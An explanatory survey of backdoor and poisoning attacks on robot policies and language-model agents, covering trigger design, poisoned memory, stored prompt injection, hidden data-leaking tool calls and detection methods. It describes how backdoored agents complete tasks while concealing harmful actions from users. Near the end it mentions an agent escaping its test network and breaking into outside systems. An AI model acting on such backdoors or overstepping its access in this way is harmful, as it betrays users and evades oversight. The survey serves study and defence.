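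Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, measured where backdoor attacks on robot models fail. They altered 1% of demonstrations so that the robot would pick up the trigger object and put it on a plate. Under every attack tested, OpenVLA-OFT nearly always approached the object. With the GoBA attack, the completion rate then fell by 50 percentage points between lifting the object and releasing it. With BackdoorVLA, it fell by 45 points between releasing the object and leaving it stable. On the Goal suite, GoBA made the robot fail its original task in 94% of episodes, but the robot completed the attacker's task in only 36%. A high failure rate on the original task is therefore poor evidence that an attacker controls what the robot does.

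### A complete sequence from 1% of demonstrations

Huang and colleagues' own attack has two stages. First, without changing the policy, the attacker adjusts the texture, position and size of a virtual trigger object to make the policy attend more to the object and less to the words that name the original target, and to bring its actions closer to those the attacker wants. The attacker then fine-tunes the policy with two small sets of added weights, one trained only on clean demonstrations and the other only on altered ones, and merges both into the model. With shared weights, updates from clean and altered data conflicted 68% of the time. Separating the weights reduced this to 38%.

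The table gives averages over the four LIBERO suites, with 1% of demonstrations altered. In the last three columns, the first figure is normal task success and the second is the share of triggered episodes in which the robot completed the attacker's task.

| Model | No attack | Huang and colleagues | GoBA | BackdoorVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 72.2% / 75.3% | 69.1% / 7.7% | 68.4% / 10.6% |
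| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 93.2% / 79.0% | 81.5% / 17.2% | 81.3% / 16.8% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 91.1% / 78.3% | 89.8% / 13.3% | 85.9% / 17.9% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 93.2% / 80.3% | 89.4% / 13.9% | 90.6% / 16.6% |

The clean models never carried out the attacker's task when the trigger was present, which suggests that the optimised object does not work simply as an adversarial example. Optimisation still matters, however. On the Spatial suite with OpenVLA-OFT, success was 86% with the full method, 20% with the original object, and 69% with the optimised object but only a single set of added weights.

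The full attack is harder than one would expect from the 1% figure because it requires control of the fine-tuning. Someone who only contributed two demonstrations to a dataset of 200 could not arrange for separate sets of weights. GoBA and BackdoorVLA, by contrast, mix altered demonstrations into ordinary training. The comparison shows what an attacker with greater access can achieve at the same poisoning rate.

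The researchers also tried the attack on a real six-jointed arm running π0.5. For each of four tasks, they used 200 clean demonstrations and two altered ones. When an extra blue cup stood on the table, the robot put it on the white plate in 46 of 80 trials and failed its instructed task in 72. Without the cup, it completed its task in 48 of 80 trials, compared with 50 for the clean model.

Defences weakened this backdoor slightly. In simulation, 5,000 steps of fine-tuning on clean demonstrations lowered its success rate from 86% to 73%, and compressing or blurring the images had a similar effect. Normal performance also fell by 3 to 5 points in these tests, so part of the drop may have come from the robot becoming less capable overall.

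### Everyday objects as triggers

*FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) altered 10% of the demonstrations for π0 and used triggers that, unlike a patch of white pixels, do not look out of place in a kitchen. Some triggers depended on the state of an object, such as a cup being upside down, and others on something in the background.

π0 generates actions by flow matching, which starts with random noise ε and gradually turns it into an action A. The intermediate points are

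A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε,

where τ runs from 0 to 1, and the network learns the direction from noise to action, A − ε. In triggered scenes, the attacker trains it to head for a different action, but only for τ up to 0.4, when the overall movement takes shape. The new action is either a fixed pose or the normal action plus a small offset that makes the gripper miss. A further loss keeps the arm's speed close to normal.

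An and colleagues counted any failed task as a successful attack. With the offset version, object-state triggers caused failure in 64% of trials on LIBERO-10, 73% on Object, 91% on Spatial and 100% on Goal. The LIBERO-10 figure includes some ordinary failures, since clean π0 fails about 15% of those tasks. Without the trigger, performance stayed within 3 percentage points of the original. On the Goal suite, the robot failed about 10% of the time when the cup was upright or on its side, so the model had learned to respond to the cup's orientation and not just its presence. Someone could still set off the backdoor by accident by turning a cup over.

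When An and colleagues adapted BadVLA to π0, it caused failure in only 11% of Goal trials with the same kind of trigger. They suggest this is because vision models learn similar representations of an upright and an inverted cup, which BadVLA has to separate.

An and colleagues chose visual triggers partly because the wording of instructions seemed to have little effect on π0. The model still put a bowl on a plate when they deleted "bowl" from the instruction. But they tested a clean model, which had not been trained to respond to a trigger phrase. TrapVLA's phrases show that training can make a model do so. In Li and colleagues' tests, a trigger word alone worked better than an object alone, with average success of 67% against 46%.

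FlowHijack's real-robot evidence consists of case studies on a Franka arm, without success rates. In one, a white bag in the background made the gripper miss an ink bottle. In another, the gripper missed a bowl when a nearby cup had its lid on.

One defence rejected movements that ended more than 10 cm from the correct target. It cut the fixed-pose version's success rate from 100% to 18%, but cut the offset version's only to 82%, because that version's movements end close to the correct target. The defender also has to know where the correct target is. After 10,000 steps of clean fine-tuning, the fixed-pose version still caused failure in 68% of Goal trials.

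### Backdoors with an off switch

An attacker can reduce accidental activation by requiring several triggers at once. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) combines up to three: an altered reading of the arm's joint positions, a faint checkerboard pattern in the camera image, and the tag [DISRUPT] at the end of the instruction. A second tag, [RESTORE], switches the backdoor off even while the other triggers remain.

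The attack altered 20% of the demonstrations. Half of these combined the physical triggers with [DISRUPT] and mostly harmful actions, and the other half combined the same triggers with [RESTORE] and the original actions. The model therefore had to use the tag to choose between harmful and original actions. The off switch, [RESTORE], may add little in practice, because the attacker could instead leave out [DISRUPT]. The joint-position trigger is also awkward, because the policy must receive the same false reading at every step while the arm moves.

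Most of the tests used SmolVLA, a model with 450 million parameters, on recorded data from two tasks. An attack counted as successful if the first action the model predicted for a recorded frame was close enough to the harmful one. The version with all three triggers succeeded on 71% and 63% of frames, and [RESTORE] reduced this to zero. No clean frame produced the harmful action, which the paper describes as perfect clean performance, but the models completed 83% to 91% of clean tasks. On OpenVLA, attack success fell to between 24% and 50%, although [RESTORE] still worked almost every time.

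STRIP, a detection method that checks how predictions vary when a defender disturbs the input, missed these backdoors on SmolVLA. A test for changes in the overall distribution of actions detected them on SmolVLA, but the paper contradicts itself about whether the test also detected them on OpenVLA. Another test detected the three-trigger version on SmolVLA by replaying a triggered input, so the defender must already have one.

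Syeda and Elmahallawy also filmed a small robot arm that veered away from its target after [DISRUPT] and worked normally after [RESTORE]. They had scripted both movements, so the film illustrates the idea but is not evidence that a trained model would behave this way on a real robot.

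## What counts as a backdoor in a language-model agent

A language-model agent acts by writing text, which surrounding software turns into searches, purchases or commands. An attacker can hide a trigger or a harmful rule in many parts of the system, and researchers disagree about which of these attacks count as backdoors.

The agent works in a loop. The user gives an instruction, q. At each step, the model writes a thought, which is a short piece of reasoning, and an action, usually a tool call. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the context. The model reads the whole context and writes its next thought and action, until it gives a final answer. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, write the thought and action at step i together as taᵢ and the tool's result as oᵢ. The model chooses taᵢ with probability

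π(taᵢ | q, ta₁, …, taᵢ₋₁, o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁).

This is the policy π(a | s) of reinforcement learning, with the context as the state.

### Where the trigger and the harm can be

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy sneakers, and an attacker wants it to favour Adidas. The trigger could be in one of three places:

- **The user's request.** The word "sneakers" makes the agent search only for Adidas products.
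- **A web page or tool result.** The agent searches normally, but picks an Adidas pair whenever one appears in the results.
- **The rest of the context.** A stored note, a file or something the agent wrote earlier sets off the same behaviour.

The harm can appear in the final outcome, as when the agent buys Adidas shoes although another pair suits the user better. It can also be limited to an intermediate step, where a user who checks only the outcome would not notice it. For example, the agent might buy the right shoes but send the request through a tool that the attacker controls, which could record private details.

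Yang and colleagues call the first kind of attack a query attack and the second an observation attack. In a thought attack, the agent takes steps that the attacker chose but still gives a correct final answer. These categories overlap because the first two are defined by where the trigger is and the third by where the harm appears. In Yang and colleagues' example of a thought attack, a request for a translation makes the agent use a particular translation tool, so the trigger is in the user's query.

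They tested the two shopping attacks on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, inserting up to 50 malicious examples into its fine-tuning data. The table gives the share of 100 sneaker requests on which the agent behaved as the attacker wanted.

| Malicious examples | Query attack | Observation attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 7–9% |
| 5 | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 51% | 48% |
| 20 | 73% | 49% |
| 30 | 83% | 50% |
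| 40 | 100% | 78% |
| 50 | 100% | 78% |

Fifty examples made up 2.6% of all the training data but 12.5% of the shopping data. The observation attack was harder to teach, and its true effect is slightly smaller than the figures in the table because clean models also sometimes picked Adidas.

The backdoored agents completed 94% and 89% of the sneaker tasks, more than the clean ones, but their purchases matched the requests less well, so a developer who looked only at completion rates would have missed the problem. With the query attack, the average purchase score was 48.3, compared with 61.8 for a model trained on 50 honest examples instead.

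For the thought attack, Yang and colleagues varied how many of 80 translation examples used the attacker's preferred tool. The backdoored agents became more likely to choose that tool and completed about as many tasks as before. But the clean model in this comparison was trained on no translation examples that used the tool. A model trained on equal numbers of examples for all three available tools would have been a fairer baseline.

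The words "sneakers" and "translate" will often come up in normal use. Yang and colleagues point out that a common trigger lets ordinary customers activate the backdoor without knowing it, which profits the attacker. Such a backdoor can stay hidden because its effect looks like a reasonable choice.

### BadAgent

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *BadAgent*, classify attacks by how the attacker delivers the trigger. An active attack puts it in the user's input, and a passive attack leaves it in the environment for the agent to find. They fine-tuned three models, ChatGLM3-6B, AgentLM-7B and AgentLM-13B, on three tasks:

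- **Operating system (active).** A short phrase added to the user's instruction makes the agent download and run a malicious program.
- **Web navigation (passive).** The agent clicks a hidden button on a web page.
- **Shopping (passive).** The agent buys a particular product when it appears on the site.

The agents carried out the harmful action in 85% to 100% of tests when the trigger was present, depending on the model, task and fine-tuning method, and never when it was absent. Further fine-tuning on clean data hardly weakened the backdoors.

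The attacker in these experiments controlled a large share of the training data. Wang and colleagues state that they altered half of the fine-tuning data, although a later table repeats the same ChatGLM3 results under the label "100%". When malicious examples made up 20% of the data, the attack on the operating-system task succeeded 100% of the time with one fine-tuning method and only 35% with the other. The rates for this task are all multiples of 5%, which suggests a test set of about 20 instructions, so small differences mean little. The results show that an attacker who publishes a fine-tuned model can plant such a backdoor, but they are weaker evidence about an attacker who can slip only a few examples into another developer's dataset.

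### Two definitions

In both studies, the rule is planted in the model's weights, so it is clearly a backdoor. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) includes this in its definition. The attacker trains the agent on task records that contain malicious behaviour, and a keyword in the user's instruction or a particular file in a directory later triggers that behaviour.

In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) defines a backdoor as a property of the whole deployed system. A backdoored system follows a malicious policy when a condition T(x, e, m, h) is true and a benign policy otherwise. The variable x is the current input, e is the environment, m is the agent's memory and h is the harness, the software that supplies the model with tools, passwords and permissions. The hidden rule for switching between the policies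 can be in the weights, the memory or the harness. Matsuoka calls a backdoor in the weights a "weight backdoor" and recommends always stating the location of the other kinds.

This wider definition comes with two tests. An implant is latent if it changes the system's future behavior but stays inactive under ordinary conditions. It is durable if it remains after the current context is cleared. The table applies both definitions to four difficult cases.

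| Case | Location of the attacker's rule | What removes it | Backdoor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes its own trigger | Model weights | Replacing the model | Yes |
| A web page contains an instruction | The web page | Clearing the context and avoiding the page | No |
| An attacker poisons the agent's memory | Memory or document store | Rebuilding the store | Only under the wider definition |
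| A software package contains malicious code | The package | Rebuilding the software and replacing exposed passwords | Not if the code acts without the model |

### A trigger the model writes itself

In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the attacker asks a harmless question, for instance about volcanoes or bank accounts, that leads the model to use the trigger word "dormant". Once the word is in the conversation history, the model complies with a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse, even though neither of the attacker's messages contains the word.

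This fits even the narrow definition, because the attacker taught the rule through fine-tuning. The training data included matched pairs of conversations in which the model complied if it had already used the word and refused if it had not. The trigger is unusual only in that it comes from the model's own output. An agent's context includes its earlier thoughts and actions, so a filter that checks only user input and tool results would miss such a trigger.

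With 5% of the training examples altered, four models complied with 84% to 100% of harmful requests after writing the word, but they wrote it in only 22% to 60% of attempts. Multiplying the two rates for each model gives a success rate of about 22% to 56% per attempt. Zhang and colleagues tested only conversations, so it is unclear how well the attack would work on an agent that uses tools.

### An instruction on a web page

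Hidden text on a shopping site that instructs agents to buy Adidas, regardless of what the user wants, is an attempted prompt injection. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) calls this indirect prompt injection because the instructions reach the model through external information instead of the user's input.

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) conflates the two ideas, saying that backdoor attacks on agents are "also referred to as indirect prompt injection attacks". They are easy to confuse because an observation attack, like an indirect prompt injection, reaches the agent through a web page or tool result, and both can end in the same harmful tool call.

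But in the observation attack, the page only lists an Adidas shoe, and the model already contains the rule that connects the shoe to the purchase. In the injection, the page contains the rule. A clean model would usually treat the listing as one product among many, but it might well obey the hidden instruction. The injection therefore fits neither definition, and replacing the model with a clean copy would not stop it.

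### A poisoned memory

Many agents save past tasks or documents and retrieve the relevant ones later. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) attacks this store without changing the model. The agents it attacks save earlier requests with their solutions. An encoder turns each new request into a list of numbers, the agent retrieves the saved requests with the most similar numbers, and the model uses their solutions as examples.

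The attacker adds a few entries to the collection the agent retrieves from, each pairing a request that contains a trigger phrase with a harmful solution. A search procedure chooses the phrase mainly so that requests containing it get numerical representations close to one another and far from those of ordinary requests. A triggered request then retrieves the attacker's entries, while an ordinary request retrieves normal ones. The search also favours phrases that read naturally and lead the model to the target action.

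Chen and colleagues tested a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent that manages health records. On average, all retrieved entries were malicious in 81.2% of triggered cases. When retrieval succeeded, the agent produced the target action 59.4% of the time. The intended final harm, such as a collision, occurred in 62.6% of triggered cases. The success rate of "over 80%" in the paper's abstract therefore matches the retrieval rate, not the rate of harm. Accuracy without the trigger fell by less than one percentage point on average.

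Some of the final harm may come from ordinary errors. With Llama 3 and one type of retriever, the health-record agent was right in only 37.7% of cases without any attack. Under the paper's attack, it took the target action in 21.5% of cases, but the reported rate of final harm was 65.6%. BadChain, an older attack, reached the same 65.6% although it filled the retrieved examples with malicious entries only 31.1% of the time. The paper reports a poisoning rate below 0.1%, which holds for the driving and question-answering agents, but two poisoned entries in the health-record agent's store of about 700 come to nearly 0.3%.

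Chen and colleagues call this a backdoor because the agent takes the attacker's chosen action when the trigger appears and otherwise behaves normally, which are the same two aims as in reinforcement learning. It also meets Matsuoka's definition, since the entries stay inactive in the store until someone uses the trigger phrase. *MemPoison* (2026) likewise describes "retrievable backdoors" and designs triggers to survive when a memory system rewrites what it saves.

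Others limit the term to attacks on training. NIST classes backdoors as a form of poisoning and says that poisoning requires control over the training process, which the AgentPoison attacker does not have. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025) lists backdoors and memory poisoning as separate kinds of attack. The narrow definition is useful in practice because someone who hears that an agent has a backdoor will probably inspect or replace its model. Neither would stop AgentPoison, since a clean model connected to the same store would retrieve the same malicious examples. "Memory backdoor" is a reasonable name for AgentPoison because it describes the behaviour and identifies the memory as the place to inspect.

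The line between a backdoor and a prompt injection is less clear when the injection is saved in an agent's memory. *MemHarmBench* (2026) gives the example of an imported note with an instruction to use the name Harbor Clearing in future expense summaries. The agent saves the instruction as a default rule. In a later session, it completes a requested summary but names Harbor Clearing as the recipient instead of Northstar Travel. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* calls this kind of attack cross-session stored prompt injection.

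The rule is durable. It has no secret trigger, but neither did the attack that responded to "sneakers". Whether it is latent depends on how often the user asks for expense summaries, so it is unclear whether the rule counts as a backdoor under the wider definition. When the attacker has not designed a separate trigger, "stored prompt injection" is the clearer name because it describes how the rule got into the agent.

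### Malicious code outside the model

In ordinary computer security, a backdoor is often code that gives an attacker access. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports such a case from March 2026. For three hours, a public software repository offered a compromised version of LiteLLM, a package that connects many agent frameworks to language models, and people downloaded it nearly 47,000 times.

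This was a backdoor in the ordinary sense but not in the sense used for agents, because the malicious program did not depend on a policy that switched to harmful actions when the agent observed a trigger. By contrast, the tampered library that Vyas and colleagues studied trained a hidden response into the agent's network, so the agent would still have a backdoor after its owner removed the library.

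A component can also contain instructions for the model instead of code. For example, a plugin's description might tell the agent to forward files whenever an email mentions a certain project. An unmodified model may follow this rule, and clearing the conversation does not remove it. Matsuoka counts this as a harness-level backdoor if the rule is hidden, but the narrow definition excludes it.

### BackdoorAgent and the meaning of persistence

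*BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "backdoor" broadly and divides attacks by the part of the agent that the attacker tampers with. Planning attacks affect the model's reasoning, memory attacks affect what it retrieves, and tool attacks affect the results it receives. The trigger can appear elsewhere. AgentPoison, for example, tampers with the memory, but its trigger is in the user's request.

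The framework runs seven attacks on agents that answer questions, write code, use websites or drive. The plan, retrieved text and tool result from each step become part of the context for the next, so malicious text that enters at one stage can later influence the others.

For GPT models, the paper's abstract gives "trigger persistence" rates of 43.58% when the attack targets planning, 77.97% when it targets memory and 60.28% when it targets tools. Feng and colleagues report the same numbers in their results as average attack success rates, so they seem to measure how often attacks succeeded, although the name suggests how long a trigger survived. These can differ, because an attack can succeed at once without persisting, and a trigger can stay in the context for many steps without affecting anything.

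Averaging the results for GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini on the code, question-answering and driving tasks reproduces the three figures. They leave out the web agent, where none of the attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded more than 9% of the time. Including the web results would lower the figures to about 37%, 68% and 52%. The planning figure comes from a single attack, BadChain. The tool figure combines one attack that averaged 88% with another that averaged 33%.

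These averages exclude BadAgent, the attack that fine-tunes the agent's language model, so they provide little information about backdoors in the narrow sense. On five open-weight models, Feng and colleagues report success rates of 7% to 27% for BadAgent, far below the 85% or more originally reported. They used larger models and different tasks, and implemented every attack as a change to one component of their own framework, so their version of BadAgent may differ substantially from the original.

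In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measure persistence more directly, although they call the attack prompt injection rather than a backdoor. They add a malicious instruction to one tool result, let the agent continue with new tasks, and track the instruction through five memory systems. Persistence means the agent later retrieves an entry that contained the instruction from the start, while propagation means it retrieves the instruction from an entry the memory system created or rewrote afterwards.

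When malicious instructions were optimised for each memory system, agents running GPT-5.6 Luna retrieved them in 31% to 93% of later tasks but acted on them in only 9% to 46%. The retrieved text came from the original entries alone in 37% to 63% of cases, from later entries alone in 1% to 18%, and from both in the rest. Ordinary use can also crowd out the instructions. In tests that mixed several kinds of task, agents using the memory system Letta acted on them in about 15% of later tasks when memory started empty, but in none when it already held around 50 earlier conversations.

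## Hidden tool calls by backdoored language-model agents

A tool call takes effect as soon as the harness runs it, often with the user's permissions, whereas a chatbot's answer has no effect until someone acts on it. The user may see only the agent's final reply, which can be entirely correct, as in a thought attack, where the harm is limited to an intermediate step.

Agents in earlier backdoor studies wrote their actions as text for one particular program to interpret. Modern agents use tool calls, which name a function and supply its arguments in a standard format. *Kerkoporta* argues that standard formats make backdoors more dangerous because the same model can make the same harmful call in many harnesses.

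Matsuoka lists five conditions for a backdoored agent to leak data: it can read a secret, the trigger appears, it has permission to act, a route to the outside is open, and an attacker can receive the data. For example, a model on a computer with no network connection can't send data out on its own, whatever its weights contain.

### A leak that looks like a search

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes an attack called Back-Reveal. The attacker fine-tunes an open model, publishes it as an assistant for a particular group of users, and runs a server that poses as a source of documentation. The groups in the study were livestreamers, people caring for Alzheimer's patients, and students of AI. Each trigger is a set of one to five words that these users would naturally include in a question. When all the words appear, the agent reads the user's stored details, sends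 them to the attacker's server in what looks like a search, and answers the question.

The researchers generated 2,500 training examples for each trigger and mixed in clean ones. Matsuoka puts the number of triggers at 50 per group, which makes 125,000 triggered examples per group. As with BadAgent, this attack suits someone who publishes a model better than someone who slips examples into another developer's dataset.

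Zhang and Pei tested three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, using invented user data. They counted an attack as successful if the agent read its memory and then contacted the attacker's server. Attacks succeeded in 94.3% to 98.8% of triggered requests, depending on the model, the group and the length of the trigger. In a test on 5,000 general requests, the backdoor activated falsely about 1% of the time with one-word triggers and 0.1% to 0.3% of the time with two- or three-word triggers. General requests rarely contain specialist vocabulary, so this test does not measure how often a caregiver's other questions would set off the backdoor.

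The attacker's server can also steer the conversation towards details it does not yet have. Its replies can include the trigger words, which the agent then repeats, so the backdoor stays active even if the user's next message does not contain them. Zhang and Pei estimated the leakage from single-turn success rates and did not measure it in real conversations. They assumed a profile of ten details, with up to two new ones leaking in each successful turn.

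By the paper's estimate, a fully cooperative user would lose about 7.8 details in five turns. If there were only a 50% chance at each turn that the user stayed engaged and the trigger remained active, the loss would be 2.6. These figures are rough, since the paper's formula gives only about 5 to 6.5 details for the cooperative user with the measured success rates.

### Coding agents that reason before they act

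*Kerkoporta* plants backdoors in two models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, that write out their reasoning before each action. The user's request is harmless, and the trigger reaches the agent in a tool result, such as the name or contents of a file. The paper tests three outcomes: deleting the user's working files, leaking the commands the user types, and giving the attacker remote access. Deleting the files ends the task and is easy to notice. With the other two, the agent can complete the user's task and mention only that work in its report.

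Each poisoned example had a clean counterpart with the same surrounding text but no trigger, so the model would learn to respond to the trigger itself. When there were 25% as many poisoned examples as clean ones, the attack succeeded in 86% to 100% of tasks like those in training, but in only 33% to 63% of tasks in unfamiliar code repositories. At 50%, success in unfamiliar repositories rose to between 84% and 95%, while success on tasks like those in training hardly changed.

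Someone reading the agents' reasoning could have noticed the attack, although the final reply concealed it. In the poisoned examples, the reasoning explicitly mentioned both the trigger and the harmful call. When the researchers removed these mentions from the training data, the attack's success rate in unfamiliar repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger one. Reading the reasoning may not expose other backdoors, since *Kerkoporta* cites work by Severi and colleagues on poisoned models whose reasoning looks harmless.

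Planting the backdoor made both models worse at ordinary coding, so the researchers then briefly trained them with reinforcement learning on clean tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the smaller model's score fell from 42.9% to 38.1% with the backdoor, then rose to 40.9% after reinforcement learning. The larger model's score fell from 54.3% to 47.4%, and was 47.3% after reinforcement learning. *Kerkoporta* reports that reinforcement learning recovers most or all of the lost performance, but for the larger model this is true only if runs that exceeded the time limit are excluded. The extra training did not weaken the backdoor in either model.

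The attack's success also depended on the harness. The poisoned examples came from Claude Code, where the attack succeeded in 97% of tests with the smaller model and 91% with the larger one. In Codex, which formats commands differently, success fell to 37% and 63%. The researchers also trained versions that responded to the trigger only if the harness offered a particular tool. These succeeded in 63% and 95% of tests with the tool and in none without it, so a buyer who tested the model in a harness without that tool could miss the backdoor.

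### Poisoned traces and environments

Developers often train agents on traces, which are step-by-step records of how a person or another agent completed a task. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned the traces used to train two kinds of agents: those that use a shop's customer-service tools and those that browse the web. When the trigger appeared, the agent was meant to leak the user's information or the aim of the task. The poisoned agents did their normal tasks about as well as agents trained on clean traces, and better than the original models did before this training.

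The attack needed few poisoned examples but worked reliably only above a sharp threshold. Among 4,000 customer-service examples, 40 poisoned ones had no effect, 80 caused a leak in 1% of tasks, and 100 caused a leak in 97%.

An attacker without access to the dataset can also poison traces by hiding an instruction in a web page or tool result. Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning. A "teacher" agent obeys the instruction while collecting traces, and a smaller agent is then trained on those traces. In their experiments, poisoned traces made up 5% of the customer-service data and 2.3% of the web data. When the trained agents met the same instruction again, they leaked information in 100% of customer-service tasks and 92% of web tasks.

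This attack combines a backdoor with prompt injection, because the instruction that serves as the trigger also tells the agent what to do. Even without the poisoned training, the smaller agents followed the instruction in 17% of customer-service tasks and 41% of web tasks. The poisoned training raised these rates by 83 and 51 percentage points, respectively.

An attacker could intervene even earlier by publishing documents that a developer later collects from the web for pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) that included poisoned documents, then used clean data to turn the models into command-line agents. The backdoor was meant to make the agents download and run a program from the attacker's server.

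One trigger was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a kind of file path that could occur naturally on the target's computer. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, took the target action at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts with the natural trigger and 10.5% of prompts with the rare one. A success rate of about 8% per try could produce the 92.7% figure, but an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success.

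The table compares the smallest amounts of poisoned data that worked.

| Study and agent | Smallest amount with any effect | Larger amount |
|---|---|---|
| Boisvert and colleagues, customer service | 80 examples (2%): 1.0% success | 100 examples (2.5%): 97.1% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, web | 225 examples (0.5%): above zero | 454 examples (1%): 99.1% |
| Hu and colleagues, rare trigger, 32 tries | 2,500 documents (0.0005%): 1.4% | About 500,000 documents (0.1%): 10.5% |
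| *Kerkoporta*, unfamiliar repositories | 25% of the clean total: 33–63% | 50% of the clean total: 84–95% |

The percentages are not directly comparable. A small share of pretraining data can be a very large amount of text, and the 1.4% comes from a single training run. Another single run reached only 0.8% at a poisoning rate 20 times higher. *Kerkoporta* reports no rate below 25%, so a smaller amount might also have had some effect. Its tests used new repositories, whereas Boisvert and colleagues tested their agents on new tasks in the same kind of shop or on the same set of websites.

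In several of these experiments, the backdoor survived further training. Boisvert and colleagues found that heavily poisoned customer-service agents still leaked information in more than 90% of tasks after fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples. In a separate test, three rounds of reinforcement learning raised normal task success from 35% to 45% but left the leak rate above 99%. The reward counted only completed tasks, so it did not discourage leaks. However, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning erases some agent backdoors, weakens others and leaves others intact.

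### Agents that operate screens

Some agents work from screenshots and respond by tapping, typing or scrolling. To press a button, such an agent must turn a description, such as "the Submit button", into a position on the screen, a step known as visual grounding. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked this step in *VisualTrap*. Their backdoored models clicked on a small patch of visual noise wherever it appeared, regardless of what they had been told to click. As with a hidden tool call, the agent's written plan can be correct while its action is wrong.

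With 10% of the grounding examples poisoned, two models clicked on the patch in about 94% and 95% of tests on average, compared with 2% to 3% for clean models. The backdoored models' accuracy on ordinary screens was within a percentage point of normal. Ye and colleagues report that poisoning 5% of the examples was also enough, and that a backdoor trained on web and phone screens worked on desktop screens too. The backdoor could persist through fine-tuning on clean data for particular tasks.

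A phone notification can also carry a trigger. Luo, Zhu and colleagues (*AgentRAE*, 2026) trained phone agents to take a different action for each of several app icons, so an attacker could control an agent by sending its owner messages through different apps. They first trained the model to tell the small icons apart, then to connect each one with an action. With three triggers, average success was 90% to 96% across four agents, compared with 37% to 82% for ordinary data poisoning. They also report success above 90% with ten actions.

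These tests used recorded screens, so an agent's actions did not affect what it saw next. The clean agents completed at most 12% of whole tasks, which makes the attack's effect on normal use hard to judge. Because the triggers are icons of popular apps, an ordinary message from a friend could set off the backdoor, and a user who received many messages might soon notice something wrong. Luo and colleagues measured false activations only with notifications from apps whose icons were not triggers.

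Simpler attacks can be easier to spot. *Hidden Ghost Hand* (2025) tested two older text-poisoning methods on a phone agent. Both made the agent choose the type of action the attacker wanted in at least 96% of triggered tests, but they lowered its accuracy at choosing the right type in normal use from 97% to below 75%.

### Evidence from real use

In all of these studies, the researchers trained the backdoored models themselves and tested them on benchmarks or in isolated environments. Matsuoka, who reviewed sources up to 5 August 2026, found no public forensic confirmation of a backdoor in the weights of a released model. This is only weak evidence that no such backdoors exist. A poisoned memory or an instruction on a web page can produce the same record of tool calls as a backdoor in the weights, so investigators cannot identify the cause from that record alone.

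The closest real incidents involved instructions or code outside the model. In July 2025, an official release of Amazon Q, a coding assistant, included an attacker's instructions to delete files and cloud resources. A syntax error in the malicious code kept them from running. The following month, malware in packages for Nx, a software development tool, tried to use coding agents already installed on victims' computers to find sensitive files. Matsuoka also cites a study that examined 98,380 public "skills" (add-ons for agents) and confirmed 157 as malicious.

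An agent can also do harm with its tools without a backdoor. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test network during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Matsuoka attributes this to the agent's pursuit of its assigned goal and to weaknesses in the surrounding systems, not to a backdoor.

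## Detecting a backdoor by searching for its trigger

A buyer who receives a finished agent has to decide whether some input makes its policy switch to a different behaviour. Ordinary test runs rarely answer this, because a well-made backdoor stays inactive in them. Most detectors therefore search for the trigger itself. When the trigger is a series of moves by an opponent, *Plan2Cleanse* writes the search as

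maximise, over the moves a₁, …, a_T, the average of Σ γᵗ⁻¹ · (−rₜ),

where rₜ is the suspect agent's reward at step t. In words, the defender looks for the moves that cost the suspect the most.

A defender can't find the trigger by trying every possible sequence of moves, because there are far too many. BackdooRL is an attack in which an opponent's moves make the victim lose. In the humanoid races used to test it, each move consists of 17 numbers, so a ten-step trigger consists of 170. The defender also doesn't know how long the trigger is or what the agent will do when it appears.

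### Why methods for image classifiers carry over badly

Kiourti and colleagues tried two existing defences for classifiers on their backdoored Breakout agents. One, activation clustering, examines the training data. It assumes that a backdoored network reaches the target output in one way when the trigger is present and in another when it is absent, so that activity in the network's last layer forms two clusters. Triggered states were too rare in the training data to form a cluster. Even when they made up 10% of the sample, they fell inside one of the two clusters, apparently because ordinary states already led the agent to the target action in two different ways. Dividing the data into three clusters did separate the triggered states, but the researchers could tell only because they already knew which states were triggered.

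They also considered spectral signatures, a method that removes training examples with unusual last-layer activity and then retrains the network. A classifier can retrain on the remaining labelled images, but a reinforcement learning agent has no correct labels to learn from, and retraining it in the environment may expose it to the attack again. Both methods also need the training data, which an outsourced trainer may not provide.

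The other defence they tried, Neural Cleanse, doesn't need that data. For each possible output, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the network choose that output whatever else is in the image. If one output needs a much smaller patch than the others, the network may have a backdoor. On the agent with a targeted backdoor, Neural Cleanse recovered a patch close to the real one. On the untargeted agent, which acts at random when triggered, it produced a different pattern for each of the four actions, and none was the trigger. Continuous actions are a further problem because the defender can't list every output and search for its patch.

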